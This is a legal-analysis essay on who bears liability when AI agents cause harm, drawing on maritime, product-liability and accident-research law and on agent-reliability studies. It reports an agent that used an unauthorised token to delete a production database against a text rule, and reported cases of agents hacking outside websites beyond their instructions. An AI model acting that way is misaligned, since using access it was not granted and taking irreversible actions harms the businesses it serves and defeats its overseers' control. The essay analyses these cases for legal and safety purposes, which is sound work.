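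Conway did not decide whether the app was defective, because a judge at that stage assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether the plaintiff could win, as The Dispatch explains. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that such early victories might give plaintiffs false hope. Ramakrishnan lists three more cases filed between August and November 2025, two against OpenAI and one against Character Technologies. In one of them, *Raine v. OpenAI*, OpenAI responded that the user already had a mental illness, so the parties may dispute causation as much as the design.

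Garcia's case suggests that an agent's destructive command might be easier to treat as a product failure than a chatbot's advice. Sharkey describes an older ruling in which a court refused to treat a guide to wild mushrooms as a product because it conveyed ideas. The court contrasted the guide with aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products. A company would struggle to defend a command to delete a volume as an idea, because the command goes directly to another computer and takes effect without anyone being persuaded.

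The agent would still have to count as a product. In 2023 a California state court refused to treat social media platforms as products, but in 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was one. Sharkey would ask whether a company mass-markets the software and exposes many people to the same risk. A standard coding agent would qualify. An agent that a developer had fine-tuned on one law firm's documents might be closer to a service, for which courts usually require proof of negligence.

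Ramakrishnan identifies a larger gap in product liability, which applies to products that someone has sold or otherwise distributed. A developer that uses its own unreleased agent has done neither. He notes that such an agent has already hacked into another company. The victim of that kind of attack would need to rely on negligence or some other part of the law.

### Is every error a defect?

Agents will always make some mistakes. If every harmful mistake counted as a defect, the developer would in effect insure everyone the agent might harm. Herbosch rejects that rule because a product can produce a wrong result without being defective.

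Strict liability can easily follow, without anyone intending it, from how developers define AI safety measures. The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026) summarises an argument by Mark Geistfeld, a law professor working on the American Law Institute's project on AI liability. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate under specified physical conditions, so an airbag that follows the specification has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is still hurt. Developers usually define an AI safety measure by its result, such as "do not crash", so every crash departs from what they intended and counts as a malfunction under the 1998 Restatement, even if nobody could have prevented it.

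Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax", because it penalises developers for adding safeguards. A company that programmed its agent never to delete live data would be strictly liable whenever the safeguard failed, while a competitor with no safeguard would face only a claim about its design. Geistfeld would instead ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers expected. If the developer has adequately warned them that the safeguard cannot stop every accident, they will not expect it to.

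This solves the problem only if courts are strict about what counts as an adequate warning. Buyers learn almost nothing about the risk of losing a database from a notice that AI can make mistakes. Test results showing how often the agent deletes data without permission would be more useful, similar to the rated load of a shackle.

Sharkey also denies that product liability demands perfection. Abbott wants a negligence standard for machines that are safer than people, partly because he fears strict liability would delay their use. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Sharkey replies that the main test for design defects already balances risks and benefits. That test can also detect faults that a comparison with people would miss. If an agent destroys the wrong data half as often as human engineers do, but an easily added confirmation step would halve the rate again, the agent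 might pass Abbott's test and still have a defective design.

### Finding a safer design

A claimant may struggle to propose a safer design if nobody designed the part that failed. Ramakrishnan points out that developers discover a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, through an automated process of trial and error. The developer's mistake may instead have been to release the model without enough testing, and asking a jury to consider "an alternative design" would be a confusing way to raise that question. In Herbosch's example, a self-driving car crashes in unusual circumstances, and the victim might have to show that the developer should have anticipated and tested for that particular crash.

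Sharkey answers that claimants can support a claim about the product with evidence of how the developer cleaned its data and tested its model. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey argue that the design-defect standard can help courts deal with systems whose inner workings nobody can explain. A claimant doesn't need to know why a model issued a command if she can show that a reasonable change would have prevented the harm.

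For agents, many such changes are made outside the model. Programmers write the software that asks for confirmation, restricts passwords or keeps deleted files for two days, and they can test each feature as they would any other software. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) drew on 283 reported failures of automated systems and classed missing safety features as a type of engineering failure. The alternative-design test works well for these features but is much less helpful if the complaint is that the model should have had better judgement.

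Agents also change after they are sold. Peck predicts that software updates and hidden technical capabilities will make the alternative-design requirement obsolete, and would instead hold makers to what consumers reasonably expect. Sharkey adds that manufacturers can have a duty to warn about dangers they discover after the sale.

The duty to warn could extend to a company that supplied only the model. In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that manufacturers of bare metal equipment, such as turbines, could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added. By analogy, a model developer that knows its customers give agents access to live databases may have to warn them about the danger, even if another company built the agent.

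Herbosch allows for a different kind of alternative: leaving the task to a person. If an agent's work offers little advantage over a human engineer's and carries more risk, using AI at all could be the design defect. A court would then have to compare the agent with a competent human, as it would under the crew standard. But here the comparison would help it decide whether the company should have sold the product for that task.

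### Lost records and lost income

Product liability helps least with the kind of loss PocketOS suffered. American law provides compensation for physical injury and property damage, but Herbosch notes that it consistently excludes purely economic loss. The rental firms' lost bookings would probably count as purely economic loss. A court might treat erased records as damaged property, but PocketOS would have to persuade it.

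Herbosch considers this exclusion a weakness in current law. Removing it would greatly increase what developers might owe, since one deletion can interrupt hundreds of businesses, each of which may have customers of its own. Companies can allocate some of these losses by contract, as shipping companies and cargo owners do. But a small software firm may have as little bargaining power as the shippers who had to accept carriers' exclusions before the Hague Rules. Tschider lists contractual limits on liability among the main obstacles to recovering for harm caused by AI.

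## The case for judging whoever put the agent to work

PocketOS lost its database because of its agent, its token, its backups and a missing confirmation step. Some officials and scholars think it matters little whether we call such an agent bad crew or bad equipment. They ask whether the whole arrangement, including the agent's permissions, the backups and the supervision, was fit for the task, and who set it up. Many of them refuse to treat the agent as an actor.

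### The man with the hammer

At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson rejected the idea that agents "have wills and desires of their own". According to Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), he added that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences.

A hammer is a good comparison for an agent that carries out a harmful order, but less so for one that nobody told to do harm. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) notes that AI companies have disclosed cases in which agents went beyond human instructions and hacked outside websites. Ferguson's claim that people gave the orders may be true of some of these cases, but not of PocketOS.

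The argument does not depend on Ferguson's claim about orders. Brinsa points out that an agent may work out its own intermediate steps, but its power to do damage comes from the access people give it. Somebody chose the model, issued the password and decided which commands would need approval. A company could then be responsible for damage it made possible, even if it never asked the agent to do it.

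Ferguson has previously taken a narrower view of when developers should be held liable. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, Ferguson warned that punishing a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool would threaten innovation. On the same day, according to Brinsa, Ferguson supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. By that reasoning, what Cursor told customers about its guardrails would matter more than the fact that its agent could delete things.

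Ferguson wants to use the FTC's existing powers, and the agency confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others. But Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that American hacking laws fit agents poorly. The main one covers only people who access a computer intentionally, so it might not apply to a company that never meant its agent to break in. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports similar doubts among experts. The White House is still relying on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe.

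### A defence that California has removed

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Legislative staff called the bill "largely preemptive" in the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) because nobody had yet tested that defence in court. They expected companies to argue that the AI was an independent cause that broke the link between the companies' conduct and the harm.

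The staff gave the example of a company that skips safety tests on its navigation software. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian still has to prove that the company designed or tested the software badly. The company cannot defend itself by saying that the software "decided" to accelerate, but it can argue that the carmaker should have fitted a manual override, and a court may reduce the damages for that reason.

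TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability and did not show courts how to divide fault among several parties. The Senate added a clause that lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. This largely answers the objection about strict liability, but the law still doesn't say how to divide fault. If a rental firm sued PocketOS in California, PocketOS could not use the defense that the agent had acted on its own. It could argue that nobody would expect that a token for managing web domains could be used to delete storage, and that Railway and Cursor shared the fault.

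### An airline's chatbot and a search engine's summaries

A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar excuse before California passed its law. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. According to a page linked in the same answer, the airline did not accept claims after travel.

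Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

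The airline's argument would have been strange even about a human clerk, since employers usually answer for what their staff tell customers. Rivers asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and found that it had not. He did not ask what a competent clerk would have said or whether the software was defective. The airline offered no information about the nature of its chatbot, so this small-claims decision gives little idea of how much testing would have been enough.

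The Munich regional court LG München I (2026) dealt with false statements in Google's AI summaries on 28 May 2026. People who searched for a publishing house with the German word for "scam" read in the summary that the publisher lured customers into unwanted subscriptions. The system had confused the publisher with other companies. Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and had to act only after someone told it about an obvious violation.

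The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and ordered it not to repeat most of the disputed claims. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the summaries were newly worded and contained claims not found in any source, and that victims would otherwise have no remedy. German law does not require proof of carelessness for such an injunction, so in that respect the ruling is stricter than the one in Moffatt.

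Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on this position and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. But Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims, reasoning that users understand the summaries as drawn from other websites. The claims differed from those in Munich, so both decisions could stand. So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026) reported that Google was also preparing to appeal the Munich judgment.

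Moffatt's case and the Munich case both concern statements to the public, while the PocketOS agent changed another company's systems. Google had also developed the system it was running, so the Munich court did not need to divide responsibility between developer and deployer.

### Conduct as evidence about people

Suppose a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent starts several others that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) use this example in *Operational Agency* to show how everyone might escape liability. Nobody can sue the agents. The user asked for something lawful, and the developer can say it supplied a general-purpose tool.

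They propose that courts examine the agent's behaviour for evidence about the people behind it. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its ability to predict outcomes for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. The court would then divide the blame by mapping how the people, companies and AI systems had affected one another. The agent would gain no rights or duties. Roman law similarly made masters liable for business their slaves conducted, depending on how far the masters had authorised it, although the slaves were not legal persons.

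In a case like PocketOS, the court might start with the agent's persistence after the failed login and ask how Anthropic and Cursor had trained and instructed it to handle obstacles. The agent wrote that it had guessed what the deletion would affect, so the court could check whether it had guessed the same way in earlier tests. Because the rule against destructive commands was only text, the court could also ask who chose to rely on text instead of blocking those commands.

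The difficult step is inferring a person's fault from an agent's behaviour. A model may pursue a goal in a way that its developer neither wanted nor expected. Even if the model could predict a harm, that does not prove that anyone at the company did or should have. A court can use the behaviour to decide what to investigate, but it will still need test records and design decisions to show that somebody was careless.

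### Where an accident inquiry begins

Accident researchers have long warned against ending an investigation with the person who made the last mistake. In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason distinguished active errors, which operators make and which have almost immediate effects, from latent errors by designers and managers, which may do no harm for years. One of his cases was the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing 193 people. It had sailed with its bow doors open because the assistant bosun, who should have closed them, was asleep in his cabin. But the master had no light on the bridge showing whether the doors were shut, and the company had turned down requests from its masters for one.

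Reason later compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Suppose an agent tries to delete the wrong data once in 10,000 tasks, a confirmation prompt stops nine out of ten attempts, and backups fail one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the company permanently loses data about once in ten million tasks. If the backups are on the volume that the agent deletes, they are lost too, and the rate rises to once in 100,000 tasks. Moving the backups to a separate volume would reduce the risk as much as making the agent a hundred times more careful.

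Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argued in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006) that an operator's error should be the start of an inquiry. People usually do what makes sense to them at the time, so the investigator has to reconstruct what they knew and what they were trying to do. An investigator can do much of this for an agent without assuming it has a point of view. She can recover the instructions, files and error messages the agent was processing when it made the error, and run the agent again with one of them changed.

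Not all of this research carries over to software. One argument for avoiding blame is that frightened employees hide their mistakes. An agent has no job to lose, although the company that sells it may have reasons to keep quiet. Reason also still thought individuals should be judged. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), he recommended asking whether another person with the same training would have done the same thing in the same circumstances, which is very close to the crew standard.

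### This ship on this voyage

Seaworthiness also depends on the arrangement as a whole. The Hongkong Fir's old engines needed a better staff than the ship's owners had supplied, and in the case of the CMA CGM Libra, the passage plan was part of seaworthiness too.

If we apply the prudent-owner test to PocketOS by analogy, a careful deployer who knew about the token, the backups and the lack of a confirmation step would have changed something before starting work, whichever model the agent used. Crane did not know what his token could do, but that would matter only in deciding whether he had exercised due diligence.

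Courts still look at the crew separately when they need to. Davison criticised the Happy Aras's passage plan but found that the master's incompetence had made the ship unseaworthy. An accident researcher might have spent more time on why nobody had corrected the way the officers kept watch, given that the master had worked for the owner for three years. The researcher can list many contributing causes and recommend changes to all of them, but a court has to decide whether a particular party's failure was serious enough to make that party pay.

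### A dental practice with a faulty agent

Suppose a dental practice with six employees buys an agent to manage its patient records. The agent merges records that look like duplicates, and sometimes merges twins' records because they share a surname and a date of birth. The developer could find this fault by running thousands of test cases, but the practice could not, and it might have nobody who could read the agent's logs. If a twin's allergy disappears from the records, judging only whoever put the agent to work would hold the practice responsible for a fault it had no realistic way of finding.

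AB 316 does not go that far. It applies to developers as well as users, and the practice could still argue that it could not have foreseen the error. Brinsa would separate the developer, the deployer and the user, and ask who created the dangerous condition, who could reasonably have prevented the harm, and what each had told its customers. The developer would then be responsible for the faulty merging, and the practice for any failure to keep backups. A shipowner who buys faulty software could make a similar argument.

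The practice would still have to prove the developer's share, mostly with evidence that the developer holds. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need tamper-proof logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. A large company can employ someone to keep such logs, but a dental practice would depend on its supplier for them.

Strict liability for AI companies would relieve small deployers of much of this burden. But Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it might not work, could hold back open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. Some of the small firms the rule was meant to protect would then have to compete with their own suppliers.

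### The agent's own fitness

Judging the whole arrangement still requires judging the agent. A stray token may be harmless if the deployer can rely on the agent to leave it alone, just as an open porthole may be harmless if the owner can rely on the crew to close it. Two firms might each leave the same token in a readable file. One uses an agent that asked permission before using an unfamiliar password in every one of several thousand tests. The other uses an agent that took the password without asking in one test out of fifty. A prudent deployer might accept the first arrangement but not the second, and the only difference between them is the agent. To decide how good an agent has to be, she would need to ask what a competent engineer would do or what a buyer could expect of a sound product.

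Supporters of the third view can reply that the deployer should restrict the agent until its character hardly matters. An agent that can only read files and draft changes for an engineer to approve needs little trust, and the one at PocketOS did not need control over live storage to fix a login in a test system. This is good advice for many tasks, but a company that wants an agent to manage its storage has to let it delete some things, and then needs to know how often it deletes the wrong ones.

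## What one failure proves, and when a failure is only temporary

After an agent fails, its deployer has to decide whether to keep using it, usually long before a court looks at the case. Shipping law seems to offer two conflicting precedents. It treats a rope as defective if it breaks once under a proper load, but only occasionally finds a sailor incompetent on the basis of a single incident, as it did in the Star Sea case.

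Both rules rest on the same reasoning. A failure proves more when unfit ropes or sailors fail much more often than sound ones do.

### Ropes, officers and agents

Suppose sound rope breaks under its rated load once in a million lifts, and rotten rope once in a hundred. A break is then 10,000 times more likely if the rope is rotten. Even if only one rope in ten is rotten, we can be 99.9% sure that a rope that breaks was rotten.

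Good officers fail far more often than good ropes. Suppose a competent officer makes a serious mistake on one watch in a hundred and an incompetent one on one watch in ten, only ten times as often. If one officer in ten is incompetent, an officer who has just made a serious mistake has a 53% chance of being incompetent, which is a reason to watch him closely but hardly enough to dismiss him.

For an agent, suppose a sound one fails one task in 1,000 and an unfit one fails one in 20. The deployer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its agent is unfit. If the agent fails its very first task, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts the chance that it is unfit at

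(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.85.

An unfit agent is 50 times more likely to fail than a sound one, so each failure multiplies the odds that the agent is unfit by 50. Each success multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.999, or about 0.95, because even an unfit agent succeeds 19 times out of 20. It therefore takes about 78 successes to cancel one failure, whether they come before or after it.

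| The agent's record | Chance that it is unfit |
|---|---|
| 1 failure, no successes | 85% |
| 1 failure, 78 successes | 10% |
| 1 failure, 200 successes | 0.02% |
| 2 failures, 200 successes | 1.2% |
| 3 failures, 200 successes | 37% |
| 4 failures, 200 successes | 97% |

The 200 successes count for this much only if they tested the same thing as the failure. PocketOS's agent could have finished hundreds of tasks without ever being locked out of a system with a spare token available. If only three of the 200 tasks gave an agent access to a stray password, and the same two failure rates apply to those three, then after one misuse there is an 83% chance that the agent is unfit to work near passwords.

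How much a failure proves also depends on the starting estimate. If careful testing had already reduced the estimated chance that the agent is unfit to 1%, a failure on the first task would raise it only to 34%. A deployer that did no testing has less reason to attribute a failure to bad luck.

The calculation also assumes that every agent is either sound or unfit. An agent that fails one task in 200 would fit a record of one failure and 200 successes better than either type, but the calculation would classify it as sound. The deployer would then rely on an agent that fails five times as often as the deployer thinks.

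Some failures are also much stronger evidence than others. Sound coding agents often write code that fails a test, so one such failure is weak evidence that an agent is unsound. A sound agent should almost never erase storage it has not identified, so even one failure of that kind is strong evidence. The rule for ropes suits that kind of failure, at least until the deployer has investigated, and the rule for sailors suits ordinary mistakes.

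### What a clean record leaves open

A record without failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below some limit, which depends on the number of runs. An agent that fails one task in 100 has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so after 300 clean runs a deployer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at this confidence level is three divided by the number of clean runs. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks would take about 30,000 clean runs.

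Safety engineers in older industries often cannot rely on clean records. Rabanser and colleagues note in their work on agent reliability that the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate through operation alone would take about three billion hours without such an error. Engineers instead have to show that a catastrophe would require several independent parts to fail together.

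An agent that rarely fails will still fail regularly if it is used enough. If it fails once in 10,000 tasks and its customers give it a million tasks a day, it fails 100 times a day. Each firm that gives it 50 tasks a day will see a failure about once every 200 days, and may honestly describe that failure as isolated. If the developer collects the reports, it will see a failure about every 15 minutes.

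In Usner's case, a winch operator lowered a sling too fast, and that one careless movement did not make the ship unseaworthy. The comparison with an AI agent is weaker because copies of the agent may be working at thousands of other firms with the same tendency to fail. The agent's failure may look like an isolated act to the firm, but for the developer it is closer to a condition of the product. One sailor's mistake is little evidence about other sailors, but an agent's failure at one firm is evidence about the agent at every other firm, just as a flaw in one length of rope casts doubt on the rest of the coil.

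### Running the task again

The owner of the Happy Aras made little effort to find out why the ship's master had failed. The Admiralty Court learned that nobody had held a formal inquiry. The owner's manager said only that he thought it "strange that this captain was distracted", and the master later left by mutual agreement.

A deployer can rerun its agent in a copy of the system, where it can't destroy anything real, to see whether it fails again. Even a thorough inquiry could not have put the master back on the bridge to see whether he would miss the turn again. If the agent deletes the volume in all 50 reruns, it has a lasting flaw. If it deletes the volume once, it probably has a low but persistent failure rate. Even if it never deletes the volume, its failure rate could be as high as 6%.

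Rabanser and colleagues examined agents' reliability by running them five times on each task. They used 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and customer-service tasks from a second benchmark, τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. An investigator looking into an apparent failure should likewise check that the agent actually failed.

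Their twelve measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For consistency, they compared the outcomes, steps and costs of repeated runs. For robustness, they reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time. For predictability, they checked whether the agent's stated confidence matched its results.

Agents that could solve a task often failed on some runs. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most models coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task.

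Five runs are enough to identify an agent that succeeds about half the time, but not to find rare failures. The unfit agent in the calculation above, which fails one task in 20, would pass all five runs 77% of the time. The study also covered only two benchmarks, connected the model to its tools in only one way on each, and used a language model to judge safety. A deployer with a different set-up would have to repeat the tests.

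### Narrow weaknesses

A failure can also be repeatable without showing general incompetence. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models had no tools, so the exam tested basic skills, not agents at work. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

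The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their estimated chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in a row, averaged 85.8%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got wrong only some of the time.

A model that failed one variant was only slightly more likely to fail the others. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, had a 93.8% chance of answering a given question correctly four times in a row. If its failures on different variants had been unrelated, it would have passed 77.4% of the groups (0.938⁴), but it passed 80.5%. When a leading model failed any variant in a group, it usually failed only one.

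However, different models often failed on the same variant. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong at least once. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three variants produced only 11 between them. So models from several companies can share a very narrow weakness. The master of the Clan Gordon also had one narrow gap in his knowledge, but the ship's owners could have filled it or hired someone without it. A deployer that switches to another company's model may find that it has the same weakness.

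People made mistakes too. Four people answered the first question in each group once, without tools, and got 90.8% right. A reviewer attributed every wrong answer to the person and none to the question. Miscounting some mugs does not make these people incompetent. But the scores do not show how often models make mistakes in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed. People did best on questions about pictures, where the models did worst, so an agent may most need checking on tasks that look easy to a human supervisor.

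### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into a systematic part and a random part, using a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

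Suppose two agents each attempt the same ten coding tasks many times and fail 10% of the time overall. One always fails the same task and passes the other nine, so all of its error is bias. The other fails each task on one run in ten. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, its error on each task is 0.1, of which bias² is 0.1² = 0.01 and variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so 90% of its error is random.

Hägele and colleagues tested models on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, generally running each one at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors.

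Harder tasks take longer, which might explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared runs of the same task. Among attempts at the same coding task, a larger share of the error was random in those with more actions than usual, although longer and shorter attempts scored about equally well. This suggests that long runs fail less predictably, but not that they fail more often. A run may also be long because something has already gone wrong. The models dated from 2025, and these attempts were much shorter than the sessions some agents now complete.

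They expect advanced AI to fail more through something like industrial accidents than through the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Such failures would not necessarily be less harmful. If an agent either passes or fails a task, the random share of its error on that task equals its pass rate. So if an agent wipes a database on one run in 1,000 of the same task, 99.9% of its error is random, but the randomness doesn't reduce the damage from that run.

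Random errors will not always dominate, either. In one family of models they tested, the larger models' errors on easy questions were more systematic than the smaller models'. The top performer in the study by Kelly and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, fits this pattern. It was right 97.8% of the time on one try and had a 97.9% chance of at least one right answer in four tries, so nearly all its errors came from questions it kept getting wrong.

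Averaging several answers reduces random error. When Hägele and colleagues did this with one model, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. An irreversible action such as deleting a volume can't be averaged, but a deployer could have three separate runs propose a command and proceed only if they agree. If each run independently makes the same mistake one time in 20, all three will make it one time in 8,000, but if the mistake is systematic, they will agree on it every time.

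### When illness is an excuse

A competent person can also fail because of a sudden illness, and courts sometimes excuse that. English shipping law offers little guidance on this beyond the inconclusive Rio Tinto case. American courts have dealt with the question more often in road accident cases.

A recent example is the Washington Court of Appeals' *Brant v. Shaw* (2025). James Shaw, a doctor, drove into the back of a car stopped at a red light. He had suffered a stroke that day and argued that he could not have foreseen it. But he had already had two transient ischaemic attacks, brief blockages in the blood supply to the brain that one expert called warning strokes. Five days before the collision, his own doctor had diagnosed an irregular heartbeat, which raises the risk of a stroke, and prescribed a drug. Shaw took the first dose on the morning of the collision. His doctors had never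 told him not to drive.

The trial judge dismissed the claim against Shaw, but the appeal court revived it. A driver who relies on sudden incapacity has to prove that he could not have foreseen it. The court listed four kinds of relevant evidence: the number and frequency of previous episodes, their circumstances, how well treatment could be expected to control the condition, and what the driver's doctor had advised. Shaw also had to show that the stroke had caused the collision. He remembered hearing the crash, which cast doubt on whether he had been unconscious.

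Carrier Management (2023) reported on a Massachusetts driver who lost consciousness because of untreated sleep apnoea and hit a bus. The state's appeals court held that such a driver could be liable, even without a diagnosis, if he knew or should have known of the risk. By analogy, developers could not excuse an agent's failure rate by saying they had never measured it.

A first fainting attack is easier to excuse. In *The Wilkesbarre*, an American case from 1907, the master of a tug fainted at the wheel and the tug hit a steamer lying at a pier. The court accepted that he was ordinarily competent and had never had such an attack before. Even so, the tug had to prove that the accident was inevitable, because the steamer had not been moving.

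### Is random variation an illness?

An agent can do a task correctly on Monday and fail the same task on Tuesday with nothing changed. Rabanser and colleagues found such differences even after setting the models' "temperature" to zero, where the model allowed it. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. They attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and how busy the servers are.

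The variation behind this failure is part of how the agent always works, so it was there when the developer released the agent and when the deployer put it to work. A developer might compare the failure with a faint, because nothing in the task caused it, nobody could have said when it would come, and the agent was working normally again a minute later. But a master who faints for the first time at sea was healthy when his ship left port.

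The Washington court's test also makes the comparison difficult for a developer. The court asked whether the driver had information that he might become incapacitated "at some uncertain point in the future", so an illness can be foreseeable even if the driver doesn't know when it will strike. A developer that has measured a failure rate of one in 10,000 knows the number and frequency of past episodes better than any patient does. At a million tasks a day, it can predict the next day's total number of failures fairly accurately, though not which customers they will affect.

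The developer still has two reasonable replies, the first about what it could have foreseen. Brant's lawyers argued that the collision only had to fall within a general field of danger that Shaw should have anticipated. The court disagreed and held that Shaw had to have been able to foresee a specific event, his loss of consciousness. On that reasoning, the developer would have to know, or have reason to know, that its agent sometimes did something like erasing storage it had not identified, not just that AI makes mistakes.

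The other reply is that a known risk may be small enough to accept. The Washington court discussed an earlier case about a bus driver who had a cardiac arrest at the wheel. He had diabetes, high blood pressure and other conditions that increased his risk of heart disease. But he had never lost consciousness before, and none of his doctors thought it unsafe for him to drive a bus. The courts held that he could not have foreseen the cardiac arrest.

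This reply works better for one bus driver than for an agent with thousands of copies. Suppose every master in a fleet had a one in 10,000 chance of fainting on each watch, and the fleet's masters stood a million watches a day. About 100 of them would faint every day. The owner could foresee this even if no master was to blame for fainting, so a prudent owner would put a second person on every bridge.

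A developer in this position should therefore defend the failure rate itself. It might show that human engineers fail more often, that further training would have achieved little, or that confirmation prompts and backups would prevent most of the harm. These arguments concern reasonable care or the safety of a design, and they may succeed. But to make them, the developer must produce its test results, which it would not have had to do if it could plead sudden illness.

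### Tired crews and long sessions

Fatigue is a closer match for what may happen to an agent over a long session. Clark, in *Seaworthiness and the human element*, writes that a seafarer's working environment may make him incompetent and the ship therefore unseaworthy. An owner who sends an officer to sea without enough rest should expect him to make mistakes.

A deployer also decides how long an agent works before a person checks it or starts a new session. If the agent fails more often after several hours in the deployer's tests, the deployer can set a limit. If the deployer has never tested sessions that long, it does not know whether the agent is fit for them, even if the agent's record on short tasks is excellent. The evidence from Hägele and colleagues is a reason to run the test, but it is not enough to determine the limit.

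Tired people often notice that they are tired. The Washington court discussed another bus driver who had blacked out because of a prescribed drug. He was not negligent just for taking it, since nobody had told him about its side effects, but a jury could still blame him for driving on after he began to feel drowsy. Agents are less dependable at noticing trouble. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each task. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on the GAIA tasks they were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the latest were worse. A deployer should not count on an agent to report that it is no longer fit to continue.

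### Three bad changes at Anthropic

Some failures are temporary and come from outside the model. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that its coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. Its report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The company had fixed all three by 20 April.

On 4 March it had lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before acting, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep messages short, and later one test showed a 3% drop in performance. Both changes were design decisions that turned out badly, and neither resembles an illness.

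The change of 26 March is a better candidate. To save time and cost, Anthropic meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. But a bug made the program keep clearing it at every later turn. The agent kept working, but with less and less of a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The same model worked normally in sessions that had never been idle that long.

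For two weeks, a capable agent was unfit for some of its work, and then it recovered. The bug had gone unnoticed in human and automated reviews, in several kinds of test, and in use by Anthropic's own staff. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from the normal variation in user reports.

Still, Anthropic could not plead illness as a driver can, because its own update caused the problem. The master of the St Angus fainted from food poisoning. If the shipping company had served the same bad meal to every master in its fleet, it would have had to explain how the food went bad. Anthropic could argue that it tested the update carefully, and the number of checks that missed the bug supports that. But under strict liability for a defective product, that care might not be a defence.

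A deployer has a better claim to the excuse. A firm that had tested Claude Code thoroughly in February would have had no reason to expect it to lose track of its reasoning in late March. The firm could say that the agent was fit when deployed and that the trouble came from elsewhere. That excuse would weaken as signs of trouble accumulated, just as it did for the drowsy bus driver.

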